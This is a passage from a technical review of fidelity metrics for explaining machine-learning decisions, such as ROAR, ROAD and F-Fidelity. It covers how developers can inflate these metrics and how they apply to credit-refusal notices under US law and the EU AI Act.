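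They tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three image datasets and trained five networks for each altered dataset. They trained 2,700 networks in total, including those for a companion test that kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random.

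To justify retraining, Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends only on whether z is positive, and a is nonzero for four features, so only those four carry the signal. All 16 share the noise η in different amounts, given by d, and ε adds a little separate noise to each. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features using what they call the worst possible ranking, which puts the twelve without signal first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until all twelve were gone.

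However, that ranking is less wrong about the original model than it looks. The twelve features contain the shared noise, and a least-squares model gives them weights that help cancel the noise in the other four. In a simpler case, where feature a is signal plus noise and feature b is the noise alone, the best model is a − b, which depends on b even though b can't predict the label by itself. So accuracy fell without retraining at least partly because the analyst had removed features the model used. ROAR's better result shows that it measures what information the data contain, which isn't always what the model uses.

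*GANMEX* (2020) similarly argues that ROAR mainly indicates which features matter in the dataset, because it measures a series of retrained models. Suppose a bank's model uses only missed payments, which rise with debt. A faithful explanation names missed payments. But a model retrained without that column can use debt instead and predict about as well, so the correct explanation gets a poor score.

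Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one being explained, and that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is removed. They recommend checking several levels of removal. This can show that some features are redundant, but not which of them the original model relied on.

### Information in the shape of the hole

A retrained network can also learn from where the pixels are missing. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) briefly mentions this weakness, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measures it. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and the analyst paints it grey. The retrained network can still answer perfectly from the position of the grey patch, so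 the explanation appears to have missed everything important.

Rong and colleagues express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask (the map of removed pixels) and x′ is the altered image. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The analyst wants to measure I(C; x′ | M), the information about the class that the altered image adds to the mask. I(C; M) is the information about the class in the mask itself. The last term offsets I(C; M), but it is zero if the mask is visible in the altered image. The mask is nearly always visible when the removed pixels are filled with a single colour, and all of its information about the class then counts towards the result.

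A network trained on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy when the masks came from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on whole images. This is one reason respectable explanation methods could score worse than random pixel selection under ROAR, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), hides where pixels were removed by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four at the corners have 1/12 each. If several neighbouring pixels are missing, ROAD solves the equations for their values together. It also skips the retraining, because the altered images are closer to natural ones.

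The table shows how well rankings of eight explanation methods agreed, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation.

| Rankings compared | Single-colour fill | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
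| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one explanation method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. The new fill also changed which methods ranked best. When removed pixels were filled with a single colour and the model was retrained, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four versions if the most relevant pixels were removed first and the best if the least relevant were removed first. With the new fill, it was the best in both orders. The SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions, which were clearly the best in the earlier ROAR study, ranked third and fourth. That study used other datasets, but a bank that chose an explanation method based on ROAR's results could easily have chosen a different one based on ROAD's.

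Better agreement between the two removal orders doesn't prove that ROAD is valid, because a correct explanation can do well in one order and badly in the other, just as it can on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

### Scores that improve when the map is blurred

Song, Cha and Seo, who designed neither ROAR nor ROAD, tested both in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop). They slightly blurred existing attribution maps, either with a Gaussian filter or by replacing each value with the highest one nearby. Neither operation uses the model, so neither can add information about it.

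They compared blurred and original maps on three datasets, for nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the average score in most of the 81 comparisons:

| Benchmark | Highest value nearby | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Some of the improvements were small. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar result. Its explanation method scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR before its maps were smoothed, and about the same afterward.

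Song and colleagues rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem under which processing a map without looking at the model can't increase the map's information about the model. But the processed map can still be closer to the truth. For example, averaging neighbouring readings from a noisy thermometer adds no information about the temperature, yet the average is usually a better estimate than a single reading. If attribution maps are noisy, blurring might likewise make them more faithful, and a valid metric should then give the blurred maps higher scores.

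A comparison of two random masks avoids this objection. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues ran ROAR after removing either random scattered pixels or one random rectangle of the same area. With half the image removed, accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. Neither mask depended on the model, so the difference came entirely from the shape. ROAR therefore favours compact maps, which may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad succeeded. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that those two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

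ROAD probably has the same bias, because neighbouring pixels are so similar (their correlation on CIFAR-10 is 0.89) that its fill can restore a scattered pixel almost perfectly, but not the middle of a large hole. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are along with their scores.

### Rankings that don't depend on the replacement

Analysts can replace removed pixels in many other ways. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes options ranging from the average colour to inpainting, in which a generative model fills in plausible content. The choice can change which explanation method scores best, as Tomsett and colleagues had found with just the mean and random colours. Computing Shapley values also requires removing features, so the choice affects the explanations themselves, and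 a metric may favour a method that uses the same replacement as the metric does.

Blücher and colleagues changed the measure so that the ranking of methods no longer depends on the fill, rather than looking for the best fill. They report consistent rankings across 40 ways of replacing features. Analysts would then be unable to change the ranking by choosing a different fill, and published results would be easier to compare. But the consistent ranking would still be biased if all 40 replacements favoured compact maps.

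### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues take the opposite approach and change the model, so that inputs with missing features resemble its training data. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds to each training batch a copy of every text that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Unlike ROAR, this method trains one model that the developer can deploy, and it lets the analyst score a single explanation of a single decision.

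The training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets, but it improved classification of texts with missing words by as much as 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words, which had been large on ordinary models. On those models, the least damaging options were to replace the word with a special mask token or to make the network ignore the word's position.

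Replacing the removed words with plausible ones from a language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best option. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in for how familiar the altered text is to the model, but this result suggests that accuracy can also fall when the text is familiar. If a language model replaces "tedious" with "charming", the review is still ordinary English, but the classifier should now call it positive, which counts as an error against the original label.

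The new training also worsened the fidelity scores. Hase and colleagues generated explanations by random search, which tries many subsets of words and keeps the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 points for the ordinary model to 31.6 for the retrained one (higher is better). On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, sufficiency rose from −1.5 to 15.4 (lower is better). They argue that ordinary models score better because they were not trained on altered texts, which makes it easier to find ones that push their output to one extreme or the other. If they are right, part of a good score on an ordinary model does not reflect the quality of the explanation.

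Most, but not all, rankings of explanation methods were the same for the ordinary and retrained models. One comparison that changed was on SNLI, between LIME and Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that almost guarantee the prediction. LIME had the worse sufficiency score for the ordinary model (20.0 against 11.9, where lower is better) but the better score for the retrained model (27.1 against 31.0). Each model had its own explanations, so the reversal could come from the explanations as well as the metric.

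This fix can't help an auditor who has to assess a finished model. It may also change what the model relies on, because a model that must often classify a text from a twentieth of its words is likely to rely on more of them. Hase and colleagues claim to have reduced the influence of random starting weights, but not to have eliminated it.

### A test on explanations that get steadily worse

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share β of the input. To score an explanation, they delete a random part of it, but never more than β of the whole input, so the copy is only tested on gaps of a size it was trained on. Because the training masks are random, they can't leak information about any explanation, and the same copy can be used to score every explanation method.

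For example, in an image of 1,000 pixels, a β of 10% limits the metric to deleting 100 pixels. If the metric normally deletes half of the explanation, it deletes 50 pixels from an explanation of 100, but only 100 pixels, instead of 200, from an explanation of 400. If only 100 pixels matter and both explanations contain them all, the metric deletes 50 important pixels from the short explanation and about 25 from the padded one. The limit therefore penalises padding once an explanation is long enough, much like the fixed number of deletions that Azzolin and colleagues proposed for graphs.

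Zheng and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the score stops rising once the explanation contains as many features as the most influential group. This result could help researchers choose k, the number of top-ranked features to alter. Barr and colleagues found no theory for making that choice. But the proof assumes that the explanation already ranks the features correctly.

To test the metric, they took explanations from established methods and replaced increasing amounts of each with noise, in six steps from none to all. They assumed that more noise makes an explanation worse, which gave them a known ranking to compare with the metric's. The table shows results on two image datasets when the metric removes the most important pixels. A perfect metric scores −1, and one that ranks the explanations exactly backwards scores 1. Partial removal means deleting a random part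 of the explanation without fine-tuning.

| Dataset and starting explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | **−1.00** | **−1.00** |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | **−0.60** |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | **−1.00** | **−1.00** |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | **−1.00** | **−1.00** |

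For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the explanations almost perfectly in reverse, giving noisier ones better scores. Plain removal did nearly as badly, perhaps because noise breaks up Grad-CAM's compact regions, and Wang and Wang found that scattered holes damage a network's output whatever they cover. ROAR's failure is harder to explain, because Song and colleagues found that it favours compact maps, which should have helped the clean explanation. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the mask leaked class information or that the retrained networks hadn't learned properly. An analyst evidently can't correct for ROAR's bias without knowing which effect is stronger on a given dataset.

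Unrepaired metrics did well in part of the experiment. When the metric kept the important pixels and removed the rest, every procedure in the table, including plain removal, recovered the correct order on both image datasets. Plain removal also recovered it on film reviews. On boiler sensor data, however, when important features were kept, the correlation with the known order (where 1 is perfect) was only 0.22 for plain removal and 0.36 for ROAR, compared with 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

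F-Fidelity still scores the explanation on a fine-tuned copy of the model. Hase and colleagues had objected to an earlier metric that also used a copy, because the copy may not use the same features as the model people rely on. Fine-tuning should change a model less than training from scratch does, but the ordering test can't measure the change, because an explanation that is mostly noise is bad for both models.

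Independent groups have tested some of these repairs. Rong, Song and Zheng and their colleagues published critical tests of ROAR, and Song's group also tested ROAD. The evidence above for Counterfactual Training, F-Fidelity and the replacement-independent ranking comes from their own designers. Hase and colleagues mention another group that independently arrived at an equivalent training procedure, but this does not show that the scores are valid. Most of these tests use ordinary photographs, and Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) caution that metrics developed for such pictures may not suit satellite images.

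### Comparing scores across models

*Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that the lowest and highest possible AOPC depend on how the model works. A bank comparing two loan models could therefore wrongly conclude that the one with the higher AOPC has more faithful explanations. The paper proposes rescaling each model's score using its lowest and highest possible values.

The models 3a + 2b + c and 5a + b both output 6 when all their inputs equal 1. The explanation of the first model ranks the features correctly. The explanation of the second wrongly ranks c above b, even though the model ignores c.

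| Model | Ranking | AOPC | Possible range | Position in range (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 2b + c | a, b, c (correct) | 3.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | **1** |
| 5a + b | a, c, b (wrong) | **4.0** | 1.75 to 4.25 | 0.9 |

The wrong explanation has the higher AOPC because its model's output depends mostly on one feature, which the first step removes. After rescaling, the correct explanation scores higher. *Normalized AOPC* argues that the conclusions of many influential studies are in doubt because they compared unscaled scores across models.

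Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Three features can be removed in six different orders, but 50 words can be removed in about 3 × 10⁶⁴, so most texts require an approximate search. Rescaling also doesn't remove the out-of-distribution problem. The order with the highest AOPC may create especially disruptive gaps, and a faithful explanation would then score below 1 because of those gaps rather than any fault in the explanation.

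### Raising a score without improving the explanation

A developer can exploit these weaknesses to get a good score. Blurring the maps is the easiest way to do better on ROAR or ROAD. A developer can also search for the subset of words that scores highest. Hase and colleagues found that random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, and that a more efficient search did better still. On a set of medical abstracts, the subsets chosen by the more efficient search made an ordinary model about 21 points more confident than the full text did. They recommend this search for models trained on incomplete texts. With other models, the search may score highly only because it found an input to which the model responds strangely.

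The developer can also tamper with the model. Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into ten topics and gives a football report a 0.9 probability of being about sport. If the rationale is the phrase "on Tuesday" and deleting it lowers the probability to 0.88, its comprehensiveness is 0.02. If the developer adds a rule that gives every topic a probability of 0.1 whenever a few words are missing, comprehensiveness rises to 0.8. Another rule could give the leading topic a probability of 1 whenever most words are missing. If the model previously gave sport a probability of 0.6 when shown only the rationale "the striker", this rule would improve the rationale's sufficiency from 0.3 to −0.1.

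Neither rule affects complete articles, so the model's predictions and gradient-based explanations for those articles stay the same. The trick works because the metric depends on the model's behaviour on inputs that no user will submit. An auditor could catch the first rule by scoring a random rationale, which would also get 0.8. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) takes its title from the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

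Someone can get the result they want without tampering, by making seemingly innocent changes to a metric's settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) treats this as an attack on the evaluation and reports that it caused large changes in the outcome across several datasets, explanation methods and models.

Even an honest analyst could do this by accident. If two explanation methods are equally good, each of five settings is equally likely to favour either one. If the results are also independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one setting favours the analyst's preferred method. Results from real settings tend to be related, so the chance is usually lower, but a reader who sees only the reported setting can't tell how many others the analyst tried.

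The proposed defence is to rank the explanation methods across many settings instead of one. This helps, but someone still has to choose the range of settings, and that choice can determine which method wins. In Barr and colleagues' spam-detection experiment, for example, the top-ranked method changed when the number of noisy features reached 12. If an analyst tests every number from 1 to 20, the first method wins 11 times out of 20, but if the range extends to 41, the second method wins 30 times out of 41. Fixing the range before computing any scores, and publishing the results for every setting in it, would make it much harder to pick a range that favours one method.

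## Fidelity scores in deployed systems and in law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing a loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets out the details in Regulation B and its official interpretation, including *Comment for 1002.9*, which requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

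This is a fidelity requirement, and it takes priority over plausibility. If the age of an applicant's car was a reason, the bank must disclose it even if she can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The reasons must also come from the stage that led to the refusal. If the model passes her and a loan officer then turns her down, an explanation of the model doesn't meet the requirement, even if it is faithful. The bank also can't substitute the factors that lowered her credit score, because those explain her score, not why the bank refused the loan.

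The interpretation gives two example methods for choosing reasons and allows any other that produces substantially similar results, but it doesn't prescribe a fidelity metric or a passing score. In the first method, the bank compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. The second method uses the average among all applicants instead.

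The two approved methods can give different results. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 10 points for credit history and 20 for debt. The averages are 25 and 30 points among applicants who barely pass, and 28 and 45 among all applicants. Her largest shortfall is in credit history when she is compared with applicants who barely pass (15 points, against 10 for debt), but in debt when she is compared with all applicants (25 points, against 18 for credit history). The regulation therefore allows more than one ranking of the reasons for a refusal.

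Both methods were designed for scorecards, which assign points to each factor. A neural network doesn't do this, so the bank has to get the points from an explanation method. It then has no scorecard result to compare its reasons with when judging whether they are "substantially similar".

According to the National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor*, the Act protects lenders who follow the CFPB's official rules and interpretations in good faith, even if a court later rejects those rules or interpretations. A bank that uses one of the approved example methods can probably claim this protection, but a high AOPC is not grounds for claiming it.

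### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB had issued two circulars on how the notice duty applies to complex models. In the first, Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons, according to the National Consumer Law Center's library entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. The second, Circular 2023-03, concerned the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms. In a press release about it, the CFPB warned lenders not to rely on the checklist if it fails to tell consumers accurately why they were refused.

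The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). The bureau gave general reasons, mainly that guidance should reduce the burden of compliance and that it was cutting back enforcement. It didn't argue that either circular had misread the notice duty, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

In April 2026 the bureau amended the regulation. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could count as discrimination because of its results. It also changes the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. It does not amend the section on notices, § 1002.9, and one of its new comments states that lenders must still notify rejected applicants under that section. The overview on the bureau's website,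 the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notification of adverse action as a topic.

The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, the date given in the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Several advocacy groups have sued to overturn them, but the court did not suspend them in the meantime, according to the National Law Review. The lawsuit concerns discrimination, so the duty to give accurate reasons doesn't depend on its outcome.

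The amendments may even make accurate reasons more important. The law still prohibits lenders from deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. If a bank's model relied on an applicant's postcode, a faithful explanation would reveal this and could prompt someone to investigate why the bank included postcodes, although the explanation couldn't show intent.

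Some states are adding their own requirements. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them and give them a way to correct errors. A bank can comply with this part of the law without deciding which data mattered most, so it doesn't need a fidelity metric to do so.

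### A notice that leaves out the most useful reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for choosing reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, proposed it, and the company later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors that make sense to an applicant, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

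The scores are log-odds of default, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Adding 4 to a score multiplies the odds of default by about 55.

In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and utilisation, giving each 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries.

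But correcting either of the factors omitted from the notice would lower the log-odds of default by the full 4. Suppose the applicant's predicted probability of default is 73%, the bank refuses anyone above 10%, and the utilisation figure is a clerical error. Correcting that figure would lower the probability to about 5% and get her the loan. Correcting only the delinquency would lower it to 12%, and correcting only the inquiries to 18%, so she would still be refused. The notice doesn't mention utilisation, so it gives her no reason to check that figure.

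That defeats part of the purpose of the notice. Congress wanted applicants to learn, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently or had already borrowed too much, according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. In Colorado, the applicant would at least see the utilisation figure among the data the bank used, though she would have to work out for herself that it mattered.

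Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone, as leave-one-out does, also fails as a general rule. As Shanklin and colleagues note, it credits neither of two factors when one is enough to trigger a penalty. Suppose a short history, high utilisation or both together add 8 to the log-odds, while delinquency and inquiries still add 3 and 2.5. An applicant with all four problems would again get a notice that lists delinquency and inquiries, although more than half of her excess risk comes from the other two. Shapley values do better here because they give short history and high utilisation 4 each.

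Single-factor effects can mislead even in the original example. Credit history and utilisation have the largest effects, 4 each, but once the applicant has corrected one of them (replaced it with the value in the approved reference profile), correcting the other has no effect. The table compares three possible notices, and all its columns except the correlation are in log-odds.

| Reasons in the notice | Average Shapley value | Correlation score | Drop from the better single correction | Drop from correcting both (comprehensiveness) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
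|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | **2.75** | **0.69** | 3 | 5.5 | **4** |
| Credit history, utilisation | 2 | 0.43 | **4** | 4 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation, delinquency | 2.5 | 0.60 | **4** | **7** | 6.5 |

The third notice is best for an applicant who can correct one or both of the listed problems, but neither the Wells Fargo procedure nor a ranking by single effects would select it.

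The correlation score is a variant of Faithfulness Correlation that Shanklin and colleagues derived from the procedure. They prove that it ranks notices of a fixed length in the same order as the average Shapley value does. A bank that selected its reasons with this procedure and then checked them with this metric would therefore always find that it had chosen the best possible notice. The check would reveal programming errors but not a poor choice of procedure.

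The Shapley values also don't show whether the applicant has to correct one factor or both. Credit history and utilisation get 2 each if both are needed to add 4 to the log-odds, in which case she has to correct only one. They also get 2 each if either alone is enough to add 4, and then she has to correct both. A lender that listed both factors in a notice wouldn't have to tell her which case applied, because the official interpretation doesn't require lenders to describe how a factor counted against an applicant.

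Shanklin and colleagues argue that dividing joint effects is reasonable if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. But they also argue that the regulation doesn't require this reading, and that the purpose of helping applicants counts against it. They don't propose a replacement rule. No fidelity score can justify the procedure, so a bank that uses it has to justify the choice on other grounds.

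### The choice of reference applicant

The law gives more guidance on which reference profile to use. The Wells Fargo researchers discuss several profiles and illustrate their procedure with a strong applicant, one at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the bank refused the application instead of approving it, and the first example method in the official interpretation also uses applicants who barely passed.

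The choice of comparison applicant can change the main reason even when factors don't interact. Suppose each missed payment adds 1 to the log-odds and each percentage point of debt relative to income adds 0.1. An applicant has missed three payments, and her debt is 50% of her income. Compared with a strong applicant who has missed no payments and has debt of 10%, debt contributes 4 and missed payments contribute 3, so debt is the main reason. Compared with a barely approved applicant who has missed none and has debt of 35%, debt contributes 1.5 and missed payments still contribute 3, so missed payments are the main reason.

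Each attribution is correct for its own reference profile and gets a perfect score on a metric that replaces features with values from that profile. It would score lower on a metric that used the other profile. A bank should therefore decide which comparison its notices are meant to make before it chooses a metric, and use the same reference profile for the notices and the metric.

Toy models can't show how well explanation tools work on realistic lending models. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study of consumer lending, the research organisation FinRegLab and the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess assessed commercial and open-source tools for fidelity, consistency with one another and usefulness in meeting legal requirements. Some tools reliably found features that mattered to the models' decisions, but no tool was best in every respect. Shanklin and colleagues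 note that the study used different criteria to judge the reasons the tools produced. Such results can help a lender choose a tool, but they don't establish that the lender gave a particular applicant the actual principal reasons for its decision.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. In credit scoring, developers owe this duty to the bank, not to the applicant. Their instructions to the bank must cover, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output.

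Article 86 gives the applicant her own right to ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

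Neither article requires a feature attribution or mentions a fidelity metric. The Act requires developers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is and which metrics they used, but this applies to the system's output, not to explanations of it. A bank could probably satisfy Article 86 without SHAP or LIME, for example by using a model simple enough for staff to describe directly. If the bank uses a post-hoc explanation, an unfaithful one probably wouldn't be meaningful, but the Act doesn't define how to test faithfulness.

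The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. A law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, so the postponement may not cover the applicant's right to an explanation.

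Technical standards could eventually fill the gap, because a developer that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. But no published standard appears to name a fidelity test that an explanation must pass. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that ensuring systems comply with the Act will be difficult without standard, reliable metrics. They want researchers, companies and regulators to develop such metrics for individual sectors, including finance.

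Their proposal calls for metrics based partly on human judgement, which could reward explanations for being plausible instead of faithful. A standard would also share any flaws in the metric it adopts. If regulators had adopted ROAR a few years ago, developers could have improved their scores by blurring their heatmaps. At this stage, a more useful standard would require developers to state what an explanation claims, which reference profile it uses and how they tested it.

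### When a bank can choose among explanations

The bank may want an explanation that is hard to challenge rather than the best one. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues consider situations in which the provider and the recipient of an explanation have conflicting interests. Unlike a developer debugging her own model, a bank facing a complaint may want to avoid attention to a factor that is embarrassing or legally risky. Different methods and settings give different explanations of the same decision, and because no correct explanation is known, the applicant can't easily show that the bank picked the wrong one.

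In the example with four factors, four of the six possible two-reason notices come first on at least one reasonable criterion, so the bank might have considerable freedom in choosing between them. Delinquency and inquiries come first on the average Shapley value and on sufficiency. Credit history and utilisation have the two largest single effects. On comprehensiveness, delinquency with credit history and delinquency with utilisation tie for first. If the bank bought its utilisation data from an unreliable supplier and would rather not have applicants check it, it can use the Shapley values, which leave utilisation out of the notice, and report an excellent score.

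This is different from inflating a score by tampering with the model or searching for unusual inputs. The bank doesn't have to lie about any of the explanations, because they all come from standard calculations on the real model. An auditor who repeats the calculations will get the same results.

A fidelity score provides little protection if the bank also chooses the metric. It may make matters worse, because an applicant or judge could take a high score as independent confirmation.

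Reporting scores can still be useful if a regulator chooses the metric, the reference profile and the number of reasons in advance, because the bank then loses most of its freedom to pick settings that favour its notice. If the regulator chooses comprehensiveness with two reasons, the notice that lists delinquency and inquiries scores 5.5, while the best possible notice for this applicant scores 7. The gap doesn't prove that the notice is wrong, but it gives the regulator grounds to ask why the bank left out utilisation.

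Fidelity scores can also reveal software errors. If a bank's software attached one applicant's explanation to another's letter, or reversed the sign of every attribution, the scores would probably fall to the level of random explanations or below. A metric can detect such errors even if it can't determine whether SHAP or Integrated Gradients is more faithful.

Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the choices behind an evaluation and the reasons for them, so that others can examine both. This seems more useful than reporting the score alone. It also adds little work for the bank, which has to make these choices anyway, although the bank may prefer not to reveal how its model works.

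A regulator with access to the model can test the bank's claims. If the bank claims that high utilisation wasn't a principal reason, the regulator can replace the utilisation figure, run the model again and see that the probability of default falls from 73% to 5%. An applicant usually can't do this, so she depends much more on the bank's choice of explanation.

### What each use demands of a metric

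A developer choosing between explanation methods needs a metric that ranks them correctly on average. Its scores can be wrong for individual applicants if the errors mostly cancel out. The scale doesn't need to be meaningful, because the developer only has to know which method is better. But the metric must not favour one of the methods by design, so a metric that removes one feature at a time is a poor way to compare leave-one-out with SHAP.

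The developer also needs enough cases. If one method has the better explanation for 55% of applicants, a random sample of about 400 of them is enough to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A bank with thousands of past applications can easily draw such a sample. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct a biased metric. If the bias favors the wrong method, a larger sample makes the developer more likely to choose it.

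Once a bank has deployed its model and explanation method, it wants to know if the explanations get worse. A constant bias in the fidelity score matters less for this kind of monitoring, because the bank is looking for changes. But the score should stay stable when the quality of the explanations hasn't changed, and many fidelity scores don't, because they also depend on the model and the mix of applicants.

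A change in the mix of applicants can lower the average fidelity score even if every explanation stays correct. In the toy model 3a + 2b + c, the correct explanation has an AOPC of 3.5 for an applicant with all three problems and 0.75 for an applicant with only problem c. If the share of applicants with only problem c rises from 10% to 40%, and the rest have all three, the average falls from about 3.2 to 2.4. A bank that had set an alarm for averages below 3 would then investigate its explanation software, although only its applicants had changed.

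The bank can avoid this false alarm by scoring the same stored set of applications every month. If neither the model nor the explanation method has changed, the scores should vary only because of random sampling, so a sudden fall points to a fault in the software. The stored set won't reveal problems that affect only new kinds of applicants, so the bank also needs to score recent applications and report each group's scores separately. Retraining is harder to handle because it can change the scores on the stored set even if the explanations remain equally faithful. There appears to be no published account of a lender that detected bad explanations with a fidelity metric, so it isn't known how often such monitoring would catch real faults or raise false alarms.

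Fidelity metrics face the greatest demands when someone wants to accept a single explanation as evidence, for instance in a dispute over whether a bank's notice gave an applicant the real reasons. The metric has to be right about this applicant, and an average over thousands of others is only indirect support. It also needs a threshold that separates acceptable explanations from unacceptable ones, and it has to work even though the bank may have chosen the explanation to score well on it. None of the metrics tested so far has been shown to meet these conditions. Even the best of the metrics that Chan and colleagues tested often failed to distinguish real explanations from random numbers.

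A fairly accurate metric could still be poor evidence about any single notice. Suppose 5% of a bank's notices give the wrong reasons, and a metric flags 90% of these but also 10% of the correct ones. Of every 1,000 notices, it would flag 45 wrong ones and 95 correct ones, so only about a third of the flagged notices would be wrong. The metric would be valuable for deciding which notices to check by hand, since it would miss only 5 of the wrong ones. But a flag alone wouldn't justify concluding that the bank had misled the applicant.

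For a single decision, a specific claim the bank can check by rerunning the model is usually better evidence than a general score. A claim such as "With a utilisation of 30%, you would have been approved" also tells the applicant something she can use. It doesn't cover every reason for the refusal, and it holds only for the current model and an otherwise unchanged application. The bank would also have to check that the altered application is realistic, since changing utilisation without changing the debt it is calculated from could describe an applicant who can't exist.

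No published field study appears to have tested whether notices chosen with higher-scoring methods help applicants find errors or qualify for credit later, and no published court ruling or enforcement decision appears to have depended on a fidelity score. A lender could run such a study by randomly assigning rejected applicants to notices from two legally acceptable methods and comparing how many correct their records or are approved when they reapply. This would measure the notices' usefulness rather than their fidelity, but usefulness is closer to what Congress wanted the notices to achieve.
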